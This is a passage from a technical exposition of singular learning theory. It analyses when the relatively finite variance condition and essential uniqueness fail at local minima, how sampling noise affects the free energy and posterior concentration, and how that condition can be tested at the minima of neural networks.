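The true distribution is still standard normal. At $a=1$ the radius is zero, so the model reproduces the truth and $a=1$ is the global minimum. The loss at $a=0$ is higher by $1/2$. Since $r - 1 = \tfrac12a^4(1-3a)$, the radius is above 1 on both sides of 0 as long as $|a| < 1/3$, and $a=0$ is a local minimum. On a ball of radius below $1/3$,

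$$K^*(a) = \tfrac12(r^2-1) \approx \tfrac12a^4, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f^2] \approx a^2 .$$

As before, the volume exponent at $a=0$ is $1/4$ and the variance bound fails. The local free energy has the same leading term, $-0.595\,|\xi|^{4/3}n^{1/3}$, because the fifth-power term in $r$ adds only a correction of order $n^{1/6}$. At $a=1$, the global formula holds with $\lambda = 1/2$.

The local minimum is also shallow. Towards the global minimum, the loss peaks at $a = 4/15$, only 0.0005 above its value at 0. With $\xi=1$ and $\eta=0$, the empirical loss has no local minimum near 0 until $n$ reaches about 60,000, because in smaller samples the displacement of the sample mean is large enough to remove it.

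Polar coordinates make it easy to vary the example. If the radius is $1 + \tfrac12a^{2k}$ for an integer $k\ge1$, the excess loss is about $\tfrac12a^{2k}$ and the second moment is still about $a^2$. Balancing $na^{2k}$ against $\sqrt n\,a$ as before shows that the free energy falls below $nL_n(0)$ by an amount of order

$$n^{(k-1)/(2k-1)} .$$

For $k=1$ the exponent is 0 and the minimum is regular. The exponent rises to $1/3$ for $k=2$ and $2/5$ for $k=3$, and approaches $1/2$ as $k$ grows, while the volume exponent $1/(2k)$ tends to zero. In the limit the curve is an exact circle around the truth, so every point on it is a minimiser and essential uniqueness also fails.

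Without the relatively finite variance condition, the posterior need not concentrate where the coefficient is smallest, even among parameters that represent the same distribution. In a further variant of the example, the radius is $1 + \tfrac12w^4(1-w)^8$ and the angle is $w(1-w)^8$, for $w$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$. The minimisers are $w=0$ and $w=1$, and both give the mean $(0,1)$. Near $w=0$ the curve is Watanabe's to leading order, and the coefficient is $1/4$. Near $w=1$ the excess loss is about $\tfrac12(w-1)^8$, and the mean moves by an amount of the same order, so the variance bound holds there and the coefficient is $1/8$. Jin proves that, under Watanabe's condition, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the smallest coefficient, which would be $w=1$. Here it concentrates near $w=0$, because the local free energy is $nL_n(1) + \tfrac18\log n$ at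 $w=1$ but lower than $nL_n(1)$ by a multiple of $n^{1/3}$ at $w=0$.

### How special such truths are

This happens only if the true mean is in exactly the right place, which for a plane curve means on the evolute, the curve formed by its centres of curvature. The generalization of the evolute to other shapes is called the focal locus or Euclidean distance discriminant. According to *The Euclidean distance degree of an algebraic variety* (2013), it is typically a hypersurface, with dimension one less than the surrounding space. *Euclidean distance discriminants and Morse attractors* (2024) notes that, for a smooth compact curve, the distance to a generic point has only nondegenerate critical points. A true mean drawn from a continuous distribution therefore has probability zero of lying on the evolute.

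Most points on the evolute are not counterexamples either. If the truth is at the centre of curvature for a point where the curvature is changing along the curve, the loss has a cubic term there, so the point is not a local minimum. Watanabe's example avoids this by symmetry. The curve is symmetric about the vertical axis, so its curvature has an extremum at $a=0$ and the evolute has a cusp at the origin. So in the plane, a truth at which some minimum violates the condition must be at a cusp or a more degenerate point of the evolute, and such points are typically isolated.

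This makes an exact failure very unlikely for a given minimum of a given model. Near-failures are more likely, because local minima appear and disappear as the data distribution changes. The discriminant divides the space of truths into regions where the number of real critical points is constant, according to *Infinite Euclidean Distance Discriminants* (2025). Arjevani and colleagues define a version that also lets the input distribution vary, because that changes how one measures distances between functions. A gradual change in the data that destroys a smooth, isolated minimum must move the truth across the discriminant.

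At an ordinary crossing the minimum merges with a neighbouring saddle (in one dimension, a local maximum). Just before they merge, the excess loss along the line between them is approximately $\tfrac12\delta a^2 - \tfrac13a^3$ in suitable units, with $\delta$ small. The variance bound holds, but its constant $c$ is about $\delta/2$. Noise moves the empirical minimiser by about $1/(\delta\sqrt n)$. The formula can describe the minimum only if this shift is much smaller than $\delta$, the distance to the top of the barrier, so $n$ must be much larger than $\delta^{-4}$. With $\delta = 0.01$, that means well over $10^8$ samples. If the change in the data respects a symmetry like the one in the planar model, the truth can pass through the cusp. Moving it down the vertical axis through $t=0$ does this and splits one minimum into two.

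Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, give some evidence on how often the number of minima depends on the data. They looked for the rank-one $3\times3$ matrices nearest to a random target, measuring distance by a randomly distorted quadratic form. In 2,000 trials they found a single local minimum 597 times, two 1,005 times, and three or four in the remaining 398. Under the undistorted distance there is generically only one local minimum. *The Euclidean distance degree of an algebraic variety* gives the matching geometric fact that the real part of the discriminant then has codimension two, which is too small to separate one region from another. In the distorted problem the discriminant does separate regions, so a path from a target with one minimum to a target with three has to cross it. Trager, Kohn and Bruna call the experiment rudimentary, and its proportions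 can't be assumed to hold for neural networks in general.

Where the focal-point test applies depends on the architecture. For linear networks with a smooth convex loss, Trager and colleagues prove that every local minimum that is not global comes from the shape of the function space and not from the parameterization. For squared error with normal noise, the test then determines whether the variance bound holds. By contrast, Arjevani and colleagues show that when a shallow network with polynomial activations is wide enough for its functions to fill a region of the space around them, all its non-global minima under a convex loss lie at parameters where the map from parameters to functions loses rank. Changing the parameters there can't move the function in every available direction to first order, so the curvature argument does not apply, and the truth's distance from the discriminant no longer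 determines whether the condition holds.

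## Minima that compete while computing different functions

Watanabe's planar model has a single minimiser, so it fails only the variance bound. Essential uniqueness fails when equally good parameters give different distributions. Sampling noise then makes their log-likelihoods differ by an amount of order $\sqrt n$, which is far larger than $\lambda\log n$. The same noise also affects the free energy difference between two separate minima, and it limits how well their coefficients predict which one holds more posterior mass.

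### A circle of equally good functions

Consider one neuron with a quadratic activation. The input $x$ is standard Gaussian in the plane, the label is $\|x\|^2$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the model predicts $(w\cdot x)^2$ with the same noise. The neuron responds to a single direction of the input, so it can't reproduce a target that treats all directions alike. Write $r = \|w\|$. The Gaussian moments are $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^4 = 8$, $\mathbb{E}[\|x\|^2(w\cdot x)^2] = 4r^2$ and $\mathbb{E}(w\cdot x)^4 = 3r^4$, so the expected squared misfit is

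$$8 - 8r^2 + 3r^4 \;=\; \tfrac83 + 3\big(r^2 - \tfrac43\big)^2 .$$

The misfit is smallest on the circle $r^2 = 4/3$. The loss is half the misfit plus a constant, so the excess loss is $K^* = \tfrac32(r^2-\tfrac43)^2$, or about $8(r-r_0)^2$ near the circle's radius $r_0 \approx 1.15$. The parameters with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ form a thin ring whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so every point of the circle has local learning coefficient $1/2$ and multiplicity 1.

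Opposite points $w$ and $-w$ give the same function, but any other pair of points on the circle gives two different functions. For example, a neuron pointing along the first axis depends only on $x_1$, and one pointing along the second depends only on $x_2$. Both have the same expected loss, but on a finite sample one of them nearly always fits better.

To find out by how much, let $\theta$ be the angle of $w$ on the circle, and write the input in polar coordinates as $x = \rho(\cos\phi, \sin\phi)$. With label noise $e$, the loss of a single sample is, up to a constant,

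$$\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac13\rho^2 + e - \tfrac23\rho^2\cos 2(\theta-\phi)\Big)^2 .$$

Expanding the square leaves two terms that depend on $\theta$, one proportional to $\cos2(\theta-\phi)$ and the other to $\cos4(\theta-\phi)$. Since $\phi$ is uniform, both average to zero over the population. Over a sample of size $n$ they add up to $\sqrt n\,G_n(\theta)$, and by the central limit theorem $G_n$ is approximately

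$$G(\theta) = 3.36\,(Z_1\cos2\theta + Z_2\sin2\theta) + 1.54\,(Z_3\cos4\theta + Z_4\sin4\theta)$$

for independent standard normal $Z_1,\dots,Z_4$. (The two variances are $304/27$ and $64/27$.) The population loss is flat around the circle, while the empirical loss has hills and valleys whose height, multiplied by $n$, is of order $\sqrt n$.

The free energy integral is now a product of two widths. Across the ring, the exponent is about $-8n(r-r_0)^2$, so the width is of order $n^{-1/2}$ and contributes $\tfrac12\log n$. The noise in this direction shifts the peak by a comparable distance and changes the free energy only by a bounded amount. Along the ring, the exponent is $-\sqrt n\,G_n(\theta)$. Near the lowest point of $G_n$ it is quadratic with curvature of order $\sqrt n$, so the width is of order $n^{-1/4}$, which contributes a further $\tfrac14\log n$. If the prior is positive and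 continuous on the circle, then for any fixed reference point $w^*$ with angle $\theta^*$,

$$F_n - nL_n(w^*) \;=\; -\sqrt n\,\big(G_n(\theta^*) - \min_\theta G_n(\theta)\big) + \tfrac34\log n + O_P(1).$$

The average of $\min_\theta G$, computed by numerical integration, is about $-5.2$. For a million samples, the free energy is therefore about 5,200 below $nL_n(w^*)$ on average, whereas the formula with $\lambda = 1/2$ gives a value about 7 above it. The posterior concentrates on two opposite arcs of the ring, each with a standard deviation of about 0.3 degrees.

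### Symmetries that leave the function unchanged

A circle of minimisers is harmless if every point on it computes the same function. Let $x$ be a single standard normal input and let the model predict $\sqrt3\,\|w\|^2x$, with $w$ still in the plane. If the true function is $\tfrac{4}{\sqrt3}x$, the excess loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[3\big(r^2-\tfrac43\big)^2x^2\Big] = \tfrac32\big(r^2-\tfrac43\big)^2,$$

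which is exactly the excess loss of the quadratic neuron. The volume law and the coefficient are therefore the same too. But here the prediction depends on $w$ only through $r$, so $L_n$ is constant around the circle for every sample. The integral along the ring contributes a fixed length, and the free energy is $nL_n(w^*) + \tfrac12\log n + O_P(1)$, as the formula predicts. No calculation from the population loss alone can distinguish these two models.

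Discrete symmetries are harmless for the same reason. In a tanh network with $h$ hidden units, reordering the units or flipping the signs of the weights into and out of a unit leaves the function unchanged. A minimum with no other symmetry has $h!\,2^h$ copies, all with the same empirical loss. Together they lower the total free energy by $\log(h!\,2^h)$, which is about 22 for ten units and does not grow with $n$.

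### Finitely many best distributions

*Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, by Shuya Nagayasu and Watanabe, gives a general theorem for a finite number $m$ of best distributions. It assumes a compact parameter set that splits into $m$ regions. Within region $i$, all minimisers give the same distribution and relatively finite variance holds, with coefficient $\lambda_i$ and multiplicity $m_i$. Minimisers in different regions have the same population loss $L(w_0)$ but give different distributions. Then the average free energy over samples is

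$$\mathbb{E}[F_n] - nL(w_0) \;=\; \log\frac{n^{\hat\lambda}}{(\log n)^{\hat m-1}} \;-\; \mu\sqrt n \;+\; O(1).$$

The proof splits the integral by region. Each region contributes $\exp(-nL_n(w_i))$, where $w_i$ is one of its minimisers, times a factor that the usual theory describes. The log of a sum of $m$ exponentials exceeds the largest exponent by at most $\log m$, so the region with the lowest empirical loss determines the log of the integral up to a bounded term. By the central limit theorem, the $m$ values of $\sqrt n\,(L(w_0) - L_n(w_i))$ are jointly normal in the limit, with the covariances of the log likelihoods $\log p(X|w_i)$. The constant $\mu$ is the mean of the largest of these variables. The coefficients $\hat\lambda$ and $\hat m$ are averages of $\lambda_i$ and $m_i$, weighted by the probability that region $i$ has the lowest empirical loss.

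For two distributions, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the log density ratio between them. The larger of two variables $A$ and $B$ is $B$ plus the positive part of $A-B$, and the positive part of a centred normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ has mean $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is therefore the value of $\mu$. Each distribution fits better in half of all samples, so $\hat\lambda$ is the plain average of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and a smaller coefficient gives a region no advantage in the limit.

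Nagayasu and Watanabe tested the formula numerically by fitting one sigmoid unit to a trapezoidal function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from $-2$ to $-1$, stays at 1, and falls back to 0 between 1 and 2. A single sigmoid can follow the rise or the fall but not both, so there are two best parameters, at about $(5.13, 7.71)$ and $(-5.13, 7.71)$. Both are regular, which makes $\hat\lambda = 1$. The noise has standard deviation 0.2, and calculating the variance from this set-up gives $\sigma \approx 4.4$. The predicted $\sqrt n$ term is then about $-18$ at $n=100$ and $-43$ at $n=600$, while $\log n$ only goes from 4.6 to 6.4, so the term is large enough to make the check informative. They averaged the free energy over at least 10,000 simulated datasets at each of six sample sizes between 100 and 600, and the difference between this average and the theory showed no growth with $n$. However,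 the printed prior for the first parameter is uniform on $[0,20]$, which excludes the second optimum and would remove the $\sqrt n$ term. Since the results agree with the theory, the actual computation probably covered both signs.

The theorem also has a consequence for prediction. If the expected loss of the Bayesian predictive distribution has an asymptotic expansion, it is

$$L(w_0) - \frac{\mu}{2\sqrt n} + o\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big),$$

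so the predictive distribution does better than the best parameter. Nagayasu and Watanabe explain this by the posterior's selecting the best distribution nearest to the data. That accounts for the lower free energy, but it can't account for better predictions, because the candidates all have the same population loss. The improvement comes from samples in which two candidates nearly tie. The predictive distribution is then a mixture of the two, and a mixture of different distributions has a lower loss than the average of their losses.

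For two distributions, this accounts for the whole improvement. The log of the posterior odds between them has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt n$ to leading order, so its density near zero is about $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi n})$. Integrating the reduction in loss over all values of the log odds gives $\sigma^2/2$. Multiplying this by the density gives $\sigma/(2\sqrt{2\pi n})$, which equals $\mu/(2\sqrt n)$. On the circle of quadratic neurons, by contrast, the posterior mixes slightly different functions in every sample, so the gain does not depend on rare samples in which the log odds are near zero.

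The planar model's free energy has a leading correction of order $n^{1/3}$. Nagayasu and Watanabe predict that $\sqrt n$ is the largest order possible, and a short argument supports this. Under Watanabe's usual assumptions of a compact parameter set and an analytic log likelihood, the largest difference between $nL_n(w)$ and $nL(w)$ over all $w$ is $\sqrt n$ times a factor that stays bounded in probability. Replacing $nL_n(w)$ with $nL(w)$ inside the integral changes the free energy by at most this difference.

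### When a smaller ball restores uniqueness

The local free energy involves only the parameters in the ball $B$ around $w^*$. In the sigmoid example, the two best parameters are about 10.3 apart, so a ball of radius 1 around either one excludes the other. Essential uniqueness holds on that ball and the minimum is regular, so the local formula applies with $\lambda(w^*) = 1$. The $\sqrt n$ term appears only in the free energy of the whole parameter set.

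On the circle of quadratic neurons, every ball around $w^*$ contains an arc of minimisers that compute different functions. Two of the three hypotheses that Lau and colleagues first used to derive the local formula still hold. The reference point minimises $L$ on the ball, and no nearby minimiser is more degenerate, since all of them have coefficient $1/2$. The third hypothesis, relatively finite variance, fails at every radius because of the arc.

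A smaller ball does reduce the size of the error. Suppose it contains the arc within an angle $\delta$ of $w^*$ on either side. For small $\delta$, $G_n$ is nearly linear on the arc, and its slope has standard deviation 9.1. Its lowest value is then usually at one end of the arc, and on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min G_n - G_n(\theta^*)\big] \approx -7.3\,\delta .$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and a million samples, the local free energy has a noise term of about $-73$, compared with $\tfrac12\log n \approx 7$. The coefficient of $\log n$ also depends on the sample. If the lowest point of $G_n$ lies inside the arc, the coefficient is $3/4$, as before. If it lies at an end, the posterior mass occupies a length of order $n^{-1/2}$ along the arc instead of $n^{-1/4}$, and the coefficient is 1. To keep the noise bounded, $\delta$ would have to shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. The ball's size would then be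 comparable to the width of the ring where $K^* \le 1/n$, and the volume inside the ball would no longer follow the $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ law.

If the loss is analytic, either a small enough ball around $w^*$ restores essential uniqueness, or the distribution changes continuously along a curve of minimisers that ends at $w^*$. If no ball restores it, every ball around $w^*$ contains a minimiser whose distribution differs from the one at $w^*$. Such minimisers are the points where $K^* = 0$ and the second moment of the log density ratio is positive. Both functions are analytic, so the curve selection lemma gives an analytic curve of these minimisers leading into $w^*$.

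Such a curve can also occur at a minimum that is not global. Add a parameter $t$ to the quadratic neuron and let the model predict

$$(1-g(t))\,(w\cdot x)^2 + g(t)\,\|x\|^2, \qquad g(t) = t^2(2t-1).$$

At $t=1$ the model reproduces the true function, so the truth is realizable. The model's misfit is $(1-g(t))^2$ times that of the original neuron. Since $g$ is negative or zero for $t$ below $1/2$, the circle at $t=0$ consists of local minima, with loss $4/3$ above the global minimum. The excess loss rises by about $\tfrac83t^2$ in the new direction, which raises the local learning coefficient from $1/2$ to 1. The $\sqrt n$ term is unchanged.

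An exact continuum like this requires a coincidence, such as a target with a rotational symmetry that the individual neuron lacks. A small change to the target usually removes the continuum. If the true function is $\|x\|^2 + \tau(x_1^2-x_2^2)$ with small positive $\tau$, the population loss on the circle gains the term $-\tfrac83\tau\cos2\theta$. Only the two opposite points along the first axis remain minima, and they are regular with coefficient 1. But the sample must be large enough for this term to exceed the noise. The population term $\tfrac83\tau n$ matches the typical noise $3.36\sqrt n$ at $n \approx 1.6/\tau^2$, which is about 16,000 for $\tau = 0.01$. Well below that size, the free energy behaves as it does on the exact circle.

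### Comparing two minima

Now let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be separate local minima, each in a ball on which the local formula holds. Suppose $w_A$ has the lower population loss and $w_B$ has the smaller coefficient. Set $\Delta L = L(w_B) - L(w_A)$ and $\Delta\lambda = \lambda(w_A) - \lambda(w_B)$, so both are positive. Subtracting the two formulas, and leaving out the $\log\log n$ terms, gives

$$F_n(B) - F_n(A) = n\big(L_n(w_B)-L_n(w_A)\big) - \Delta\lambda\log n + O_P(1).$$

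The difference in empirical losses is an average of $n$ independent log density ratios. It has mean $\Delta L$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma^2$ is again the variance of the log density ratio between the two. Thus

$$F_n(B) - F_n(A) = n\,\Delta L + \sigma\sqrt n\,Z_n - \Delta\lambda\log n + O_P(1),$$

where $Z_n$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is approximately normal for large $n$. More posterior mass lies near $w_B$ when the right-hand side is negative.

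Lau and colleagues describe this as a competition between energy, which is the loss term, and entropy, which is the $\lambda\log n$ term. Without the noise, the two balance when $n/\log n = \Delta\lambda/\Delta L$. For the values used earlier, $\Delta L = 0.001$ and $\Delta\lambda = 50$, the preference switches from $w_B$ to $w_A$ near $n = 6.7\times10^5$. The noise may or may not matter at that point, depending on $\sigma$:

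| $n$ | $\Delta\lambda\log n$, favouring $w_B$ | $n\,\Delta L$, favouring $w_A$ | $\sigma\sqrt n$ for $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\sigma\sqrt n$ for $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 461 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 576 | 100 | 32 | 316 |
| 670,000 | 671 | 670 | 82 | 819 |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 806 | 10,000 | 316 | 3,162 |

With $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical fluctuation moves the switching point by roughly 90,000 samples in either direction. With $\sigma = 1$, there is no well-defined switching point, because at a million samples the noise is as large as the loss term and larger than the coefficient term. The loss difference reliably exceeds the noise only when $n$ is well above $(\sigma/\Delta L)^2$, which is 10,000 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and a million for $\sigma = 1$.

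A $\sigma$ of 0.1 is small. In regression with normal noise, $\sigma$ is at least the root-mean-square difference between the two functions' predictions divided by the standard deviation of the noise. So $\sigma = 0.1$ requires the two networks' predictions to typically differ by no more than a tenth of the noise, and if they differ by as much as the noise, $\sigma \ge 1$.

### Equal losses

At equal population loss, the $n\,\Delta L$ term vanishes, and the minimum with the smaller coefficient wins only while $\Delta\lambda\log n$ exceeds the noise. With $\Delta\lambda = 5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the two are equal near $n = 4\times10^5$, where each is about 65. With $\sigma = 1$, they are equal near $n = 1{,}300$.

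If we treat $Z_n$ as normal and ignore the bounded remainder, the probability that more posterior mass lies near $w_B$ is $\Phi\big(\Delta\lambda\log n/(\sigma\sqrt n)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\Delta\lambda = 5$, this probability is 97% at $10^5$ samples, 76% at $10^6$ and 54% at $10^8$, and it tends to one half. That limit agrees with the plain average of coefficients in Nagayasu and Watanabe's theorem. As a single dataset grows, the sum of log density ratios is a random walk with mean zero. By the law of the iterated logarithm, its swings in both directions keep exceeding any multiple of $\log n$, so the minimum with more posterior mass near it changes infinitely often.

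If the two minima give the same distribution, then $\sigma = 0$ and their empirical losses agree on every sample. The ratio of posterior mass near $w_B$ to that near $w_A$ then grows like $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, up to powers of $\log n$ and a random factor that does not grow with $n$. This happens in the earlier example from Lau and colleagues, with excess loss $\|w\|^8(w_1-1)^2$, where the line $w_1=1$ (coefficient $1/2$) and the origin (coefficient $1/4$) both compute the zero function. Their plots of $\exp(-nK)$ at $n=5$ and $n=100$ show the mass moving from the line to the origin. The ratio of mass near the origin to mass near the line grows like $n^{1/4}$, so going from 100 samples to a million increases it about tenfold.

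### When a smaller coefficient means more posterior mass

In the first version of their paper, Lau and colleagues caution that a smaller coefficient is evidence of greater posterior concentration only if the two points are in the same level set of $L$, meaning that they have equal population loss. But for large $n$, equal population loss is not enough to justify comparing coefficients alone, because the energy term in their formula is $nL_n(w^*)$, and the empirical losses of two different functions differ by order $1/\sqrt n$ even when their population losses agree.

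Suppose the local formula holds at both minima. If the two parameters give the same distribution, the posterior puts more mass near the one with the smaller coefficient for all large $n$. If they give different distributions, this holds with high probability only over a range of sample sizes, where $\Delta\lambda\log n$ is larger than $n\,\Delta L$ plus a few multiples of $\sigma\sqrt n$. When the actual sample is known, one can instead compare $nL_n(w_A) + \lambda(w_A)\log n$ with the same expression for $w_B$. This comparison doesn't need $\sigma$, because the posterior depends on the empirical losses, which already include the noise.

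The remainder is bounded as $n$ grows, but it depends on the prior density and the widths of the two basins, and in a large network it can also be large enough to matter. Suppose two basins in 1,000 dimensions have the same shape, except that one is twice as wide in every direction. Their coefficients are equal, but the wider basin has $2^{1000}$ times the low-loss volume at every small tolerance, which lowers its free energy by 693. At a million samples, a coefficient smaller by 50 lowers the free energy by about the same amount.

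## Testing the condition at a network's local minimum

For regression with normal noise, the relatively finite variance condition reduces to an inequality between two functions: the network's error at $w^*$ and the change in its output as the parameters move away from $w^*$.

### The residual test

Let the label be $y = g(x) + e$, where $g$ is the target function and $e$ is standard normal noise, and let the network predict $h_w(x)$ with noise of the same variance. Define the residual and the change in the network's function:

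$$\rho = g - h_{w^*}, \qquad \delta = h_w - h_{w^*}.$$

Write $\langle\rho,\delta\rangle$ for the average of $\rho(x)\delta(x)$ over inputs and $\|\delta\|^2$ for the average of $\delta(x)^2$. The log density ratio is $f = \tfrac12\delta^2 - (\rho+e)\delta$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = \tfrac12\|\delta\|^2 - \langle\rho,\delta\rangle, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f^2] = \|\delta\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2(\rho-\tfrac12\delta)^2\big].$$

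If $|\rho - \tfrac12\delta|$ is at most $M$ on all inputs, the second moment lies between $\|\delta\|^2$ and $(1+M^2)\|\delta\|^2$. With unbounded inputs, the curve argument used for realizable truths gives a similar upper bound near $w^*$, provided the network is analytic in $w$ and the moments are finite. The variance bound therefore holds exactly when there is a $c>0$ such that, for all $w$ near $w^*$,

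$$\langle\rho,\delta\rangle \;\le\; \big(\tfrac12 - c\big)\,\|\delta\|^2 .$$

This $c$ is not the same number as the constant in the definition, but if one of them exists, so does the other.

Any local minimum satisfies the inequality with $c=0$, so the condition only adds a margin. Multiplying the residual by $1+\tau$ moves the target further from the network along the same line and changes the excess loss to $\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2 - (1+\tau)\langle\rho,\delta\rangle$. This stays non-negative near $w^*$ exactly when $\langle\rho,\delta\rangle \le \|\delta\|^2/(2(1+\tau))$, which is the residual test with $c = \tau/(2(1+\tau))$. The condition therefore holds if and only if $w^*$ would remain a local minimum after the residual is slightly enlarged. Watanabe's planar model fails the condition because moving the true mean any further away turns the minimum into a maximum.

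If $w^*$ is a local minimum for the residual $\rho$, then it passes the test with $c = (1-s)/2$ when the residual is shrunk to $s\rho$, for any $0 \le s < 1$. So for a fixed network and a fixed direction of the residual, $w^*$ can be a local minimum that violates the condition for at most one size of the residual.

### The Hessian-kernel test

At a critical point, the residual is orthogonal to every first-order change in the network's function. Kawaguchi, Huang and Kaelbling (2019), in *Every Local Minimum Value Is the Global Minimum Value of Induced Model*, prove a general form of this for finite training sets and convex losses: at any differentiable critical point, the network's outputs are the best fit within the tangent space spanned by its gradients. Their theorem covers saddles as well as minima, so we cannot use it to decide whether the condition holds. The first-order part of $\delta$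 contributes nothing to $\langle\rho,\delta\rangle$, so the residual test depends on how the network's function curves.

To second order, the Hessian of the loss splits into two parts:

$$J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla h\,\nabla h^\top\big]}_{\text{gradient part}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\rho\,\nabla^2h\big]}_{\text{residual part}} .$$

The gradient part measures how much the function changes and is never negative. The residual part measures how much the curvature of the function helps reduce the remaining error. The second-moment matrix of the log-likelihood gradient is $I = \mathbb{E}[(1+\rho^2)\nabla h\nabla h^\top]$. Its kernel is the same as that of the gradient part and consists of the directions along which the network's function does not change to first order.

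The variance bound implies $I \preceq J/(2c)$, so the condition fails if some direction lies in the kernel of $J$ but not in the kernel of $I$. The gradient and residual parts of $J$ cancel along that direction, so the loss is flat to second order even though no parameter is redundant.

The quadratic neuron $(w\cdot x)^2$ and the model $\sqrt3\,\|w\|^2x$, each with its circle of minimisers, show the difference.

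| Model | Direction | Gradient part | Residual part | $v^\top Jv$ | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(w\cdot x)^2$ | along the circle | 16/3 | 16/3 | 0 | fails |
| $(w\cdot x)^2$ | across the circle | 16 | 0 | 16 | passes |
| $\sqrt3\,\lVert w\rVert^2x$ | along the circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | passes |
| $\sqrt3\,\lVert w\rVert^2x$ | across the circle | 16 | 0 | 16 | passes |

The two models have the same Hessian, so one must also compute how much the function changes along the flat directions. An eigenvalue estimated from data is never exactly zero, so in practice one looks for directions in which $v^\top Iv/v^\top Jv$ is very large.

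A minimum can pass the kernel test and still fail the condition. If we substitute $a = s^3$ in the planar model, the gradient with respect to $s$ vanishes at the minimum and both matrices are zero, so the test passes. The distributions near the minimum are the same as before, so the variance bound still fails.

Second-order information is enough when the minimisers near $w^*$ all compute the same function and form a smooth surface with as many dimensions as the kernel of $J$. The loss then curves upwards in every direction away from the surface, so $K^*$ is at least a constant times the squared distance to it. Since $\delta$ is zero on the surface and differentiable, $\|\delta\|^2$ is at most a constant times the same squared distance, so the residual test holds. This extends the earlier proof for regular minima to minimally singular ones where the function is constant along the flat surface.

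It also makes the kernel test sufficient wherever the derivative of $h$ with respect to $w$ has constant rank near $w^*$. There, the functions near $h_{w^*}$ form a smooth surface, and the test is equivalent to the focal-point test. Harder cases arise only where the rank drops at $w^*$, as it does when two neurons coincide or a neuron has no effect.

### The self-realizable coefficient

Replacing the true distribution with the model's own distribution $p(x|w^*)$ gives a second learning coefficient at the same parameter, the self-realizable coefficient $\lambda_{\mathrm{self}}(w^*)$. In regression, we keep the inputs and generate new labels from the network at $w^*$. The excess loss is then $\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2$, the new true distribution is realizable, and the free energy formula holds with $\lambda_{\mathrm{self}}$ under Watanabe's usual assumptions. This coefficient depends on the original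 target only through the choice of $w^*$.

Under the condition, the coefficient for the real data cannot be smaller:

$$\lambda(w^*) \;\ge\; \lambda_{\mathrm{self}}(w^*).$$

The proof uses the bound $K^* \ge c\,\|\delta\|^2$ from the residual test. Every parameter with $K^* \le \varepsilon$ therefore has $\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2 \le \varepsilon/(2c)$. The low-loss set for the real data thus lies inside a low-loss set for the self-generated data, so its volume shrinks at least as fast. The same argument works for any likelihood that satisfies Watanabe's renormalizable condition, because the divergence $D(p_0\|p_w)$ on the condition's right-hand side is the excess loss of the self-generated problem.

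Equality also requires an upper bound on $K^*$. If $|\langle\rho,\delta\rangle| \le C\|\delta\|^2$ near $w^*$, then $K^* \le (\tfrac12+C)\|\delta\|^2$, so the reverse inclusion holds and the two coefficients are equal. The bound holds whenever the condition holds and the network's derivative has constant rank near $w^*$, because $\langle\rho,\delta\rangle$ is then of second order in the movement along the function surface and $\|\delta\|^2$ is of exactly second order. In that case, both coefficients are half the rank.

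Strict inequality requires a drop in rank. Let $x$ be a standard normal input, let the model predict $a^2x$, and let the target be $-x$. At $a=0$ the residual is $-x$ and the change is $\delta = a^2x$, so

$$K^* = a^2 + \tfrac12a^4, \qquad \tfrac12\|\delta\|^2 = \tfrac12a^4 .$$

The coefficient is $1/2$ for the real data and $1/4$ for the self-generated data. The condition holds easily, because every available change increases the error and $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is only about $4a^4$. The model predicting $(a^2-2a^3)x$ has the same two coefficients at $a=0$ but reproduces the target at $a=1$, so its minimum at $a=0$ is local but not global.

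Watanabe's planar model has the reverse order, with a coefficient of $1/4$ for the real data and $1/2$ for self-generated data, where the excess loss is about $a^2/2$. A value of $\lambda(w^*)$ below $\lambda_{\mathrm{self}}(w^*)$ therefore proves that the condition fails.

The converse is false. Suppose a model consists of two unrelated parts, the planar model and the model $a^2x$ with target $-x$, each with its own data. The parts have separate parameters, so their excess losses add, and so do their coefficients. Both totals are $3/4$, but the condition fails because of the planar part.

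The self-realizable coefficient is often easier to calculate, since most exact results in singular learning theory assume a realizable truth. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives explicit upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation function. By these bounds, if a single-output network has one surplus hidden unit whose weights are all zero, and the activation has nonzero slope at 0, then that unit adds at most $1/2$ to the coefficient, however many inputs it has.

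Such a bound limits $\lambda(w^*)$ only if $-\langle\rho,\delta\rangle \le C\|\delta\|^2$ near $w^*$. It would not be useful in the $a^2x$ example, because $\lambda(w^*)$ is the larger of the two.

### ReLU students that stop in the wrong place

The best-documented non-global minima of a population loss are in Safran and Shamir (2017), *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. They train a network to copy a fixed target network of the same kind. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the network computes

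$$h_w(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \max(0, w_i\cdot x),$$

with all output weights fixed at 1. The target has $k$ neurons whose weight vectors are orthogonal and of unit length. The labels have no noise, but adding noise of variance 1 would raise the population loss by a constant and leave the minima where they are.

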